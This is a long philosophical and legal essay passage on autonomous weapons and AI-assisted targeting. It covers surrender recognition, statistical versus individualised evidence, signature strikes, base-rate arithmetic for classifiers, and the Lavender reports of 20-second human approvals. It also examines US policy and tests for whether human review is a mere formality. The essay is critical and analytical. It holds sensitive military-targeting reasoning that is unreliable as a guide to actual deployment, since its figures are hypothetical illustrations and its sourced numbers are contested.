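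The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that it is much harder for a machine to recognise a surrender than to recognise a soldier. A robot might pick out soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But it could not use that rule to tell whether a man has dropped his rifle, left cover and put his hands up. Signals of surrender also vary with the situation (a warship's differ from a soldier's), so the robot would have to work out what people intend.

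Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not learn this, but he expected the difficulty to last for perhaps several decades. When he wrote, even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in natural light from a moving system. Computer vision is much better now. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can tell who is surrendering, and concludes that modern systems, despite real limitations, are a step towards less brutal warfare. An army would still have to test a particular drone to learn how often it would miss a white shirt in the smoke, since neither article can establish that.

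Sparrow considered four ways around the problem. The weapon could ask a human controller before it attacks, it could be limited to certain targets or munitions, soldiers could carry beacons that signal surrender, or armies could use such weapons only in certain domains. He thought none would entirely succeed. The beacon's flaws are the most obvious, because a soldier who has lost his can't surrender, and one who still has his could use it to set an ambush.

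His distinction between a tight and a long leash is more helpful. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, hardly anyone has time to surrender, so its targets lose very little if it cannot detect a surrender. A drone that circles for 90 minutes gives them plenty of time. On this view, the demand depends on how long the weapon operates by itself before it strikes, and a human pilot who watches a trench for 90 minutes has the same duty.

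Article 41 also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. This wording limits any advantage an army might gain from the distinction by making its weapons less able to detect such people. An army that sends a drone to circle over men waving white shirts could not easily excuse itself by pointing out that the drone was unable to detect them.

### A reviewer outside the unit

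A judge must have no stake in the case, but no one who makes decisions in combat is truly neutral. A soldier in a firefight may die if he decides wrongly, and this is not generally thought to make his shot unlawful.

Before a planned strike, there is time for the file to be examined by a reviewer who did not choose the target and gets no credit for destroying it. Military lawyers already do part of this job, although they work for the side carrying out the strike.

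A machine can be as biased as a sergeant, even though it feels no fear or desire for revenge, because the attacking force's choice of training data or firing threshold can bias it. But a reviewer can test the machine in a way she can't test the sergeant. She can rerun the software on 1,000 old cases to find out whether it treats one ethnic group worse than another, or how many people a stricter threshold would have spared.

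In *Predicting Enemies*, Deeks (2018) compared the algorithms American courts and police use with those the US military was likely to adopt. She warned of a "double black box", in which an organisation few outsiders can inspect uses an algorithm few people can explain. Her paper covered software that advises officers on whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to target, and she assumed throughout that a human makes the final decision. If no officer has to approve a strike, outside review beforehand matters more.

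### A recorded ground for the strike

Courts give reasons for their decisions so that the people affected can challenge them. The counterpart in targeting is a record, made before the strike, of why the person or object was a lawful target. Armies often keep such a record for planned attacks. A rifleman returning fire makes no record and may struggle afterwards to explain what he saw.

A machine could record far more than a person does, including the image, the score and the threshold. That would fix the fault Citron found in benefits systems that kept no record of their decisions. But that record wouldn't by itself explain a decision. Article 36 asks for a concise and intelligible account of how the features a system detected led it to classify someone as it did. Publishing the source code wouldn't provide this, because most people can't read it, and in machine learning the rule that decides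 a case may not be written in the code. Deeks adds that programmers who translate a legal idea such as proportionality into code make value judgements that only other experts can find.

She suggests that military doctrine could allow officers to ignore a prediction or give it little weight when they cannot explain its basis. An autonomous weapon has no officer at that point to make this judgment, so the equivalent would be a weapon that holds fire unless it can record a reason that a lawyer would recognise, such as "launcher on the north track, rockets loaded" rather than "score 0.97".

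Most soldiers cannot provide such a record, so machines could strengthen this safeguard. Whether they do depends on how engineers build them and on whether anyone outside the army is allowed to read the log.

### Investigation and redress

An appeal can free a prisoner, but nothing can reverse a mistaken killing, whether or not a human operated the weapon. The only remaining remedies are to investigate, compensate survivors and correct whatever caused the mistake.

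Detainees have a legal right closer to an appeal than anything available to people under attack. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets civilians interned by an army appeal against their detention, although Deeks points out that it does not expressly require the army to tell them what threat they allegedly pose. Relatives of people killed in a strike abroad have very few ways to bring a case in an American court, and even if they do, they may not know that an algorithm was involved.

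Official accounts can make the problem worse. Choo (2025) argues in *Unmasking the 'Admixture' War Paradigm* that unlawful conduct in drone campaigns has become undetectable because powerful states shift attention from how they fight to why they are entitled to fight. The Obama administration presumed that every man of military age in a strike zone was a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death, according to a New York Times report quoted in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012). This reverses the burden of proof that a court would impose, and the person best able to meet that burden is dead before the exception can apply.

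Human pilots and analysts worked under that rule, so limited redress is not unique to machines. An investigation may even achieve more after a machine error, because the same software flaw may have affected 200 strikes, and finding it protects people whom later strikes would have endangered. Investigators learn less from one exhausted gunner's mistake. It may be harder to find someone to blame for a machine error, however, since the fault could lie with the engineer, the troops who gathered the data or the officials who approved the system.

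### The gatecrasher puzzle

Loomis complained that his risk score described other people. Machines that classify people seem especially open to this complaint because they compare each person with thousands of earlier examples. But it is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with using evidence about other people to judge someone.

The standard examples come from the law of evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) begins with a bus that causes harm. In one version, a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and a court may hold the company liable. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, and courts will typically refuse to find against it. The chance of a mistake is 30% in both versions.

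The gatecrasher case is a starker version of Huq's concert. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. John attended, so the probability that he got in without paying is 99%. It seems wrong to convict him on that basis, yet we would readily convict him on a video recording with the same 1% chance of error.

Calling the better evidence "individualised", on the grounds that the video is about John and the percentage is about a crowd, doesn't solve the puzzle. The witness's reliability is a percentage too, because about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. And the crowd figure also indicates something about John.

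Enoch and colleagues base their explanation on lotteries. Suppose you buy a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be extremely confident that you lost, but you don't know it. Now suppose your ticket has a one in a thousand chance, and you look up the winning numbers in a newspaper, which might contain a misprint. Yours aren't there, and allowing for a misprint, the chance that you won is again one in a million. This time you do know that you lost.

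If you had won, you would still have thought you had lost based on the odds alone, but you would most probably have found out from the newspaper. Enoch and colleagues call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (Huq's laptop owner, who guesses the colour of his screen from how often it is blue, has an insensitive belief.) If John had been one of the ten with a ticket, a court relying on the crowd figure would still have convicted him, but a court relying on the video probably would not have.

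The philosopher Martin Smith gives a related account, in which only some mistakes call for an explanation. If the man in the video turns out to be someone else, we want to know what went wrong. But nothing has gone wrong if John turns out to have a ticket, because somebody had to be among the ten.

As Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, neither idea shows that courts *ought* to reject statistical proof. They ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They instead defend the courts with the point about incentives that Huq granted for the concert, adapting Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Sensitive evidence gives John a reason to buy a ticket because what happens to him depends on whether he buys one.

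Judges are not entirely consistent about this. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

This account gives critics of autonomous weapons limited support. Like Huq's argument, it gives reason to distrust a type of evidence, whether a person or a machine relies on it. It also treats accuracy as more important than sensitivity. If a machine working from statistics killed fewer civilians than soldiers working from what they see, the question about your children would be a reason to choose the machine. Enoch and colleagues leave open that blaming someone may require knowledge of what he did. That would matter if the killing were a punishment, but lawful killing in combat is not supposed to be one.

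### Signature strikes

The United States has killed people on evidence much like the stadium figure. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the targets are, and attack them because they fit a pattern associated with terrorist activity. Heller (2013) wrote in *‘One Hell of a Killing Machine’* that the great majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes.

One figure behind that claim comes from a Reuters report, cited in an abstract that Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012) reproduces. According to the report, only 8% of 500 "militants" killed from 2008 to 2010 were senior or mid-level figures, whose names the attackers could have known. This describes the rank of those killed and is only indirect evidence of how officials chose the targets. An American official also revealed that signature strikes had killed twice as many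 "wanted terrorists" as strikes on named people, but we cannot judge the accuracy of signature strikes from this without knowing how many others they killed.

Not knowing a target's name does not in itself make a strike objectionable. According to UCLA's report of a talk, Heller asks of each strike whether the signature is legally enough to make someone a target, and whether there is enough evidence that this person displayed it. Burying a bomb beside a road is legally enough, but a man seen digging there may be mending a pipe, so the strike may fail for lack of evidence. Being a man of military age in a hostile valley is easy to establish but is not legally enough.

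The rule for counting military-age men as combatants relies on the same inference as the stadium case. Officials defended it to the New York Times as simple logic about the people one finds in such places. But a visiting veterinarian would have been counted in the same way, so the finding about any one man is insensitive to whether he was a fighter, even if most of the men there were. The argument from incentives also applies. A farmer who knows that drones treat every man in the valley as an enemy is no safer if he refuses to join the rebels. He could leave, but he would have to give up his home to get the protection he is already legally entitled to as a civilian.

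Article 36 similarly says that because people can't easily change their sex, distinctions based on it are harder to justify than those based on insignia such as a rebel badge, which a man can choose not to wear.

A machine could apply either kind of signature. It might well outperform an analyst on Heller's question about evidence, by detecting that the man is carrying a length of pipe. The question about law concerns the choice of signature, which people make beforehand. If they choose "men aged 18 to 50", the policy is unlawful even if the machine applies it perfectly.

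### Predicting crime and predicting enemies

Deeks's additions mostly concern the quality of the data. Researchers in New York trained a bail algorithm on data from more than 500,000 defendants arrested over five years, including their criminal records, and tested it on 200,000 more, while an army at the start of a war knows very little about the people it is fighting. The soldiers who collect its data have more urgent priorities, including their own survival. In Iraq, a team that hoped to predict roadside bombs learned more from the bombs that failed than from those that went off, so its knowledge was skewed toward the least effective weapons.

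Training data can also carry the assumptions of one country into another. Many men in Afghanistan and Yemen own weapons, so a rifle there is weak evidence that someone is a fighter. Suppose 2% of a population are fighters, and 80% of fighters and 60% of civilians carry rifles. Seeing a man with a rifle then raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2% to less than 3%. If only 1% of civilians carried rifles, the probability would rise to about 62%.

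Police software could also mistake innocent contact for a threat. One program, Beware, rates people's threat level as red, yellow or green. Deeks imagines a pastor who gets a red rating because he befriends young men with criminal records. The National Security Agency has used patterns of phone contacts to find people close to al-Qaeda, a method that would be even more likely to pick out people with innocent ties, such as a pastor or a grocer.

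These problems are worse in war than in bail decisions because killing a man predicted to be a fighter never shows whether the prediction was right. When a judge releases a defendant whom the program called dangerous, the program's makers can learn from whether the defendant commits another crime. Deeks notes that an army can track the prisoners it releases in the same way. If officials record a man killed in a strike as a combatant because he was in the strike zone, the next version of the program will be trained to treat any mistaken prediction about him as correct.

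### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. An army uses software there to sort adults into fighters and civilians. The software correctly classifies 99% of each group, which is better than any vendor could honestly promise today for a crowded town.

The software correctly flags 1,980 of the fighters. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 98,000 civilians, or 980 people. Of the 2,960 people it flags, 67% are fighters, so a flagged person has a 67% chance of being one. This is slightly lower than the probability at which courts refuse to make a bus company pay damages.

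The software has not malfunctioned. It wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter. In a place where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same software would flag 891 of them and one civilian. So a figure such as "99% accurate" is almost meaningless until we know where the army will use the system. According to Deeks, the US military once had an anti-missile program that fired at anything in the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to assume that every object was hostile. The military later used the program at lower altitudes, where that assumption was wrong, and shot down two friendly aircraft.

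The example also shows a limit of the sensitivity test. There is a 99% chance that the software will not flag a randomly chosen civilian, so its findings look sensitive even though a third of its flags are wrong. The legal scholar Michael Pardo holds that *safety* should matter in law. A finding is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their own account and doubt that safety has the value he claims. Something like safety seems closer to what people living in the district need, because it takes account of how many of them there are.

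A random civilian may also be the wrong comparison. The software might flag a fighter because he lives with his brother, a rebel commander, and phones him every day. If he had never joined the rebels, he would still live there and make the calls, so the software would still flag him. Its finding about him is therefore true but insensitive. The average error rate does not show this, because most civilians do not have a commander for a brother.

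### Raising the figure

A better classifier would plainly reduce the number of errors:

| Right about fighters and civilians alike | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,980 | 980 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 1,998 | 98 | 4.7% |
| 99.99% | about 2,000 | about 10 | 0.5% |

Whether the improvement also removes the complaint depends on how it comes about. If only one person in the stadium had bought a ticket, instead of ten, the probability that John gatecrashed would be 99.9%, and convicting everyone would produce one error instead of ten. But the woman with the ticket would have the same complaint as before, that the court would have reached its verdict whatever she did.

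An army can likewise reach a better figure in two ways. It could improve the software until it is right 99.9% of the time, so that about 95% of the people it flags are fighters. Or it could keep the 99% software and use it only in districts where one adult in six is a fighter, which gives almost the same 95%. The military report would look the same either way, but the risk to civilians would be very different. Better software cuts the risk that any given civilian will be flagged from 1% to 0.1%. With the change of district, each civilian who lives there still faces a 1% risk, and the figure improves only because fighters make up more of the population.

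Better software also helps most if it improves by learning more about each person. If it now checks the shopkeeper's account book, he drops off the list because of a fact about him. This reduces errors and also weakens the objection to statistical evidence, because the finding now depends on what he actually does. If the software instead gives more weight to age, sex and street, it may identify more fighters but treat people like him no better.

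A second check doesn't always help either. If an independent program, also right 99% of the time, reviewed the 980 wrongly flagged civilians, it would clear all but about ten. But two programs that rely on phone records are not independent, and the shopkeeper's 20 calls will mislead both. The civilians still wrongly flagged at 99.9% accuracy are probably the grocers, taxi drivers and doctors whose work brings them into contact with fighters, rather than a random sample. They need a way to introduce evidence that the system lacks, which greater accuracy may not give them.

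So the demand for individualised evidence survives a good deal of improvement in accuracy, but it is a demand about what the decision responds to. It applies with most force to suspects whom an army identifies from their conduct or associations, and hardly at all to tanks. The table sets it beside the other safeguards:

| In court | Nearest counterpart in targeting | Do human soldiers provide it? | Could a machine? | Does its absence count against machines in particular? |
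|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning before an attack | Sometimes to civilians; almost never to the target | Yes, by loudspeaker or text message | No. The target rarely gets notice from anyone. |
| Hearing | Chance to surrender | At close range; not with artillery or bombs | In principle; reliability in combat needs testing | Yes, if the weapon lingers over people and cannot recognise surrender. Otherwise no. |
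| Impartial decider | Review by someone outside the attacking unit | Partly, for planned strikes; never in a firefight | It has no fear or anger, but may inherit its makers' bias | No, if outsiders may test it. All combat lacks a neutral judge. |
| Reasons | Ground for the strike, recorded beforehand | For many planned strikes; rarely under fire | It can log more than a soldier, but may not be able to explain it | Only if nobody can understand the log. |
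| Appeal | Investigation, compensation and correction | Unevenly | It can supply evidence and reveal repeated faults | No. Nobody can reverse a killing, and redress is weak throughout. |
| Individualised evidence | Evidence that would have differed had this person been a civilian | Often when they watch what someone does; not in strikes on crude signatures | Yes, if it relies on conduct and can take in innocent explanations | No, but a machine can repeat a crude signature thousands of times. |

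## When human approval counts as a decision

The usual remedy for the procedural objection is to have a person approve each attack. Premise 4 is that an autonomous weapon kills people without a human decision about each of them, so the objection no longer applies if approval counts as a decision. But if approval is only a click, the objection also applies to many weapons that armies do not call autonomous. It is unclear whether the operator who studied a picture of a truck for two minutes before approving a strike made a decision.

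### What an approval has to contain

Asaro writes that including a human is necessary but not sufficient. The person must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Without these conditions, an army could put a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams targets and have them press a button for each one. Asaro also blames whoever sets up such a system. We hold people less responsible for decisions they make in a rush or without the facts, so it is irresponsible to design a system that makes such decisions likely.

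Asaro argues that our ability to degrade human decisions to the level of a machine's is no reason to lower the standard. On this view, an army could not hurry its soldiers until they did no better than a machine and then justify replacing them on the grounds that nothing would be lost.

The time an officer needs to review a target depends on what there is to find out. Five seconds may be enough for a launcher truck alone in a field. For the shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to a rebel commander, the officer would have to learn what the 20 phone calls were about, which could take days. A fixed minimum of two minutes per target would be needlessly long for the truck and far too short for the shopkeeper.

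Asaro's list needs two additions. First, the person must have the power to refuse. An officer with an hour, a full file and excellent training decides nothing if her commander sends every strike she refuses to a colleague who approves it. Second, she should record her reasons before the strike. She can make a decision without recording it, but then others cannot easily tell whether she made one.

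These six conditions make a decision possible but don't guarantee one, since the officer could spend her hour on something else. Her approval is a decision if she considers whether to attack this person and would refuse if she found a good enough reason to. The engineers who set the software's threshold also made human judgements, as Huq pointed out, but they did so before anyone had looked at the shopkeeper's calls.

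### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army had been using it to identify people to kill in Gaza, according to Fortune (2024). The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. Progressive Hub, which republished part of the text, says all six had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

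Longreads (2024) summarises officers' accounts of Lavender, which marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen a name. One officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. An officer identified as B., quoted in Common Dreams, put the time at "just a few seconds". +972 reported an error rate of 10%, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

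Checking a target's sex can catch a mistake only when the system has marked a woman as a male fighter. It cannot show that a man is a fighter's cousin, shares a fighter's name, or left the group years ago.

The army confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. The officers' claim that approval was often a "rubber stamp" contradicts this less than it seems to, because a human can formally make every decision while spending 20 seconds on each. Lavender also falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because it identifies people and a human orders the strike. If the officers are right, though, human involvement gave the people it identified little that an autonomous weapon would not have given them.

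Both sides therefore agree that the army used AI to help choose targets. The 20-second and 10% figures are less certain because they come from anonymous officers who were mainly describing the early stages of the war, and practice may have differed between units. Bo's 2025 article still attributed the 20-second figure to a source's account. Records of how long officers spent on each file, and how often they rejected one, would settle much of the dispute.

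### Deference to a machine's advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. Citron's hearing officers showed this bias, while the probation officers in Huq's studies were too quick to reject the advice. None of them were choosing military targets, so we should be careful about using their behavior to predict what a tired intelligence officer would do.

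A high rate of agreement does not prove deference either. If software is right about 900 names in 1,000, an ideal reviewer would agree with it 900 times. To measure deference, an experimenter has to know which names are wrong and give the same files to two groups, only one of which sees the software's advice. If people without the advice spot 60% of the wrong names and people with it spot 20%, the advice has made reviewers worse at noticing errors.

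Staying alert may also become harder as the software improves. A reviewer who reads 50 names a day sees, on average, five wrong ones a day if the software errs 10% of the time, but only one every 20 working days if it errs once in 1,000 names. By then she may have stopped looking for errors.

Reviewing every target that software selects can take far less work than selecting targets without it. Suppose an army's software picks 1,000 names from a district of 100,000 adults. Reviewing each name for half an hour takes 500 hours, while doing the same for every adult would take 50,000, so the army saves 99% of the work. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that human review can work at the scale of automated decisions. He argues that if there were enough people to examine each decision and justify it as their own, they could make the decisions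 themselves without automation. This goes too far, because the reviewers only have to examine the people the software picks.

It may not be willing to pay for those 500 hours, however. The Lavender investigation quotes a writer who hoped that such technology would resolve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An army that buys software for this purpose has a reason to keep the review short.

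Clyde's other complaint is more convincing. He notes that social media companies expect content moderators to take responsibility for decisions, even though moderators must follow strict instructions and can't control the software that selects the posts they see. A military reviewer could be in the same position. If she can't change a target description that keeps wrongly selecting grocers, the main effect of her approval is that investigators can blame her.

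### A quick reviewer and a careful one

In a hypothetical case, software lists 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong. The army attacks everyone the reviewer approves. A quick reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name and checks only that the person is male. Five of the wrong names belong to women, so he catches five errors and rejects no correct names. A careful reviewer spends half an hour on each file. She catches 60 of the errors but also rejects 50 correct names.

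| | Wrong people attacked | Fighters attacked | Fighters spared | Share of attacks on the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| Quick reviewer | 95 | 900 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 850 | 50 | 4.5% |

The careful reviewer saves 55 more people from wrongful attack than the quick one, and her work takes about 494 more hours, or about nine hours for each person saved. Their error totals are close, at 90 for the careful reviewer and 95 for the quick one, but 50 of the careful reviewer's errors are fighters she wrongly spared. An army that may not attack civilians cannot treat sparing a fighter and attacking a civilian as equal mistakes. Some of the 50 fighters may go on to kill, though the army can look for them again.

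The quick reviewer improves the results slightly without considering whether anyone on the list should die. A larger improvement would not change this. Suppose the army replaces the careful reviewer with another program that rejects the same 110 names, and a soldier approves the remaining names without reading them. The results match the careful reviewer's in every column, but no human has considered any of the people attacked. Someone who values procedure only for its results should be content with this arrangement, and may prefer it because it is cheaper.

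An officer can also make a real decision about each target without making the attacks more accurate. Suppose the software lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A conscientious officer spends half an hour on each name, thinks hard about the life at stake, and refuses when he has doubts. But his file contains only the phone records that misled the software, and his doubts turn out to be unrelated to who is a fighter. He refuses 100 names, ten of them wrong and 90 correct. Of the 900 people the army then attacks, 90 are the wrong people, which is still 10%.

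The officer's decisions technically satisfy premise 2, which requires a human to decide the person's case, but it is much less clear that they amount to a fair process. The file never contained the account book, so the officer's careful thought could not have helped the shopkeeper. Asaro's condition that the decider be well informed rules this case out, but it also reintroduces accuracy, because we judge information partly by whether it helps people reach correct answers.

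Even the careful reviewer's approval gives a target only a human decider and perhaps a record of reasons, without the rest of due process, such as notice and a hearing. Critics who would accept approval as the remedy therefore cannot also hold, as premise 3 does, that an army owes its targets the same kind of process a defendant is owed. They must mean that in combat an army owes its targets only a person's consideration of the case, and they need to explain why it owes them that but not notice or a hearing.

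### The American standard for human judgement

The US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. Its current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a weapon could meet that requirement even if its operator paid no attention. A separate provision requires people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

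The standard depends on what "appropriate" means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term, with no fixed level for every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had copied the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clarify it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since there is less time to decide about an incoming missile than about a list of names, but a standard this loose makes violations hard to identify.

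The directive is more specific about information. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its users intended or, if it cannot, stop or request the operator's input. These rules help a person make an informed decision but do not ensure that the person spends enough time on it.

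The quality of human approval matters more because the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. A program that only produces a list of names would apparently be exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting the steps of an attack should itself count as a weapon system. The EU's court took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case when it treated a credit score as the decision because the lender relied on it so heavily.

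The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode. Requiring an operator's approval could therefore exempt a weapon from this review, even if the operator does nothing but approve.

The wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September 3 deadline for the revision, which was still unreleased in late September, and also requires a review every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. Its published text does not mention human judgement. A commander could be accountable for a system, and able to correct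 it, without ever considering the individual people it attacks, so the Pentagon could follow the memorandum whether it kept or dropped the 2012 phrase.

An April revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In current practice, a human initiates those actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

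A distracted officer delays the attack if the weapon needs her approval, but the attack goes ahead if she is only monitoring. In that case, her silence might mean that she considered the target and agreed, or that she was watching another screen.

### How to recognise a formality

An outsider cannot see whether an officer thought about a target, but some signs are available to anyone with access to the records. None of them is conclusive alone:

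| What to examine | Sign of a formality | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Officers approve files faster than anyone could read them | The targets were simple, such as launchers in open ground |
| Refusals | Officers refuse far fewer targets than the software gets wrong | Someone removed most of the errors earlier |
| Planted errors | Officers approve most of the false files that testers add | The files contained no clue to the error |
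| Evidence | The officer sees a name and a score but not the material behind them | A colleague examined the material first |
| Reasons | The same sentence appears in file after file | The targets really were alike |
| Power to refuse | Superiors routinely reverse refusals, or silence counts as consent | The threat left no time to wait for an answer |
| Accountability | Officers have to explain refusals but never mistaken approvals | Nobody has yet discovered a mistaken approval |

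Refusals are the easiest of these to use. If 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and the reviewers refuse only five, they have approved at least 95 wrong names. A high refusal rate proves much less. The conscientious officer with the bad file refused 100 names, the same number as were wrong, but 90 of his refusals were mistakes.

Testers can distinguish these cases by planting errors. They might add 20 false files, each containing a fact that shows the person is a civilian, and make sure that approving one cannot lead to a strike. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about 12. A reviewer who checks only whether the person is a woman would find none if all 20 files described men. Testers need to repeat the test at busy times, because officers who read carefully on a quiet morning may not do so during an offensive.

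Proposed American legislation would make some of this evidence available. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

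A record of the software's logic can show why it proposed the shopkeeper, but not why the officer agreed. To show that, the army would have to record her reasons, the time she took and the files she refused. Records of wrong names that reviewers caught before a strike would be especially useful, because investigators could compare them with the mistakes discovered afterwards. The army would also have to let someone outside it see both the software's records and the officer's. The public learned about the 20 seconds from officers who chose to talk to a reporter.

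## Whether the demand survives perfect accuracy

Reviewers, testers and investigators mostly look for mistakes, such as a shopkeeper whom software has listed as a fighter. Suppose a machine made no mistakes. No army has such a machine, and perhaps none ever will, but supporters of the procedural objection hold that killing by machine is wrong whatever the result. They should therefore be able to explain why killing by this machine would still be wrong.

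### Three meanings of perfect accuracy

A machine can be perfect only by some standard. Take a drone that hunts men with rifles in a mountain valley:

- It is perfect about the facts if everyone it aims at fits its target description. It never mistakes a pipe for a rifle, but it kills herdsmen who carry rifles against wolves.
- It is perfect about the law if every strike is lawful. It then spares the herdsmen, and anyone who surrenders.
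- It is perfect about morality if everyone it kills is morally liable to be killed.

Moral perfection is far harder to achieve than legal perfection. On McMahan's account, a soldier who fights by permissible means for a just cause is not liable to attack, so a morally perfect drone would not attack him. If an army started an unjust war, its morally perfect drones would therefore be unusable for most attacks.

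Each kind of perfection removes different complaints:

| Complaint of a person killed | Perfect about facts | Perfect about law | Perfect about morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took my pipe for a rifle | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| I had a rifle only to guard my goats | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| I was surrendering | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| I was a bystander | Remains | Remains if the harm was not excessive | Removed |
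| My side was in the right | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| You could safely have captured me | Remains | Remains, on the usual reading | Removed |
| Nobody considered my case | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The legal column is based on the assumption that the law governs only whom an army may kill and how. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also requires a human judgement about each target. If it does, a machine working alone could never fully comply with it.

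The *Mathews* test implies that a safeguard that only reduces errors is worthless once there are none to reduce. If the drone makes no factual errors, nobody needs to check its pictures for rifles, but someone still needs to ask why its target description includes them. The herdsman's complaint is about the rule, and applying the rule perfectly makes things worse for men like him, because a less accurate drone would have missed some of them.

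A targeting system that applied the law perfectly could still commit any injustice the law permits. For example, a conscript defending his country against an unjust invasion is a lawful target, and he can object to a law that lets the invaders shoot him. But a human rifleman in the invading army would be applying the same law, so the conscript's objection is not specific to machines.

Perfect accuracy also weakens some familiar objections to autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins recall an earlier reply by two of them: if the machine never errs, it is hard to see why it should matter that nobody could be blamed if it did.

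Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also denies that a machine is good enough just because it does better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow suggests that civilians can demand perfection, even though people seldom achieve it. A legally perfect machine would meet that standard, so this objection would not apply to it either. His objection about respect for the enemy would still apply, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

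The complaint that nobody considered the person's case survives all three kinds of perfection. Whether it is a good complaint is another matter.

### Two punishments and two killings

Four invented cases help to show where people think a fair process matters for its own sake:

1. A man has committed murder, and the police have it on film. A minister orders 20 years in prison without a trial.
2. An oracle never errs about guilt or about the punishment someone deserves. A court imposes whatever sentence it prints.
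3. At night, in an empty desert, a soldier hears movement behind a dune, fires blindly and kills an enemy soldier.
4. A gunner 15 kilometres away shells an enemy trench and kills two men he never sees.

Many people object to the minister's order and to the oracle, although the prisoners get what they deserve. Far fewer object to the blind shot or the shell, although the soldiers lose more than the prisoners do.

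The best explanation for why a hearing matters even when a court is perfectly accurate is that punishment involves an accusation. The court tells the defendant that he did wrong and, like the school in *Carey v. Piphus*, expects him to accept its ruling, so it owes him a chance to answer. This reason does not extend to a soldier targeted in war, who is not accused of anything and has no duty to submit.

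None of this depends on whether a machine is involved. The minister is human, and his order is objectionable anyway. No human decides about the particular men whom the blind shot and the shell kill, and most people accept those deaths. (The desert is empty for a reason. If there were a village behind the dune, we would condemn the blind shot, but on behalf of the villagers.)

We can check this explanation by moving the machine from one setting to the other. If the oracle chose the gunner's targets during a battle, it is hard to see what the men in the trench would have lost, compared with men whom a gunner shells from a map. But if a flawless drone killed a man who had left an armed group, as punishment for what he did in it, the objection to the minister's order would apply in full. Our views about courts therefore apply to killings that punish, but not to combat in general.

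A critic could reply that we accept artillery shells only because we have had centuries to get used to them. That may be true, but the critic would then have to show that firing them is wrong before using the comparison with automated judicial decisions to condemn autonomous drones.

The oracle is a less clear case than the minister. The experiments on machine judges suggest that people may not believe it is infallible. It also gives no reasons, and somebody had to define what each crime deserves. People might be much less troubled by an oracle that explained its sentences and answered the prisoner's questions.

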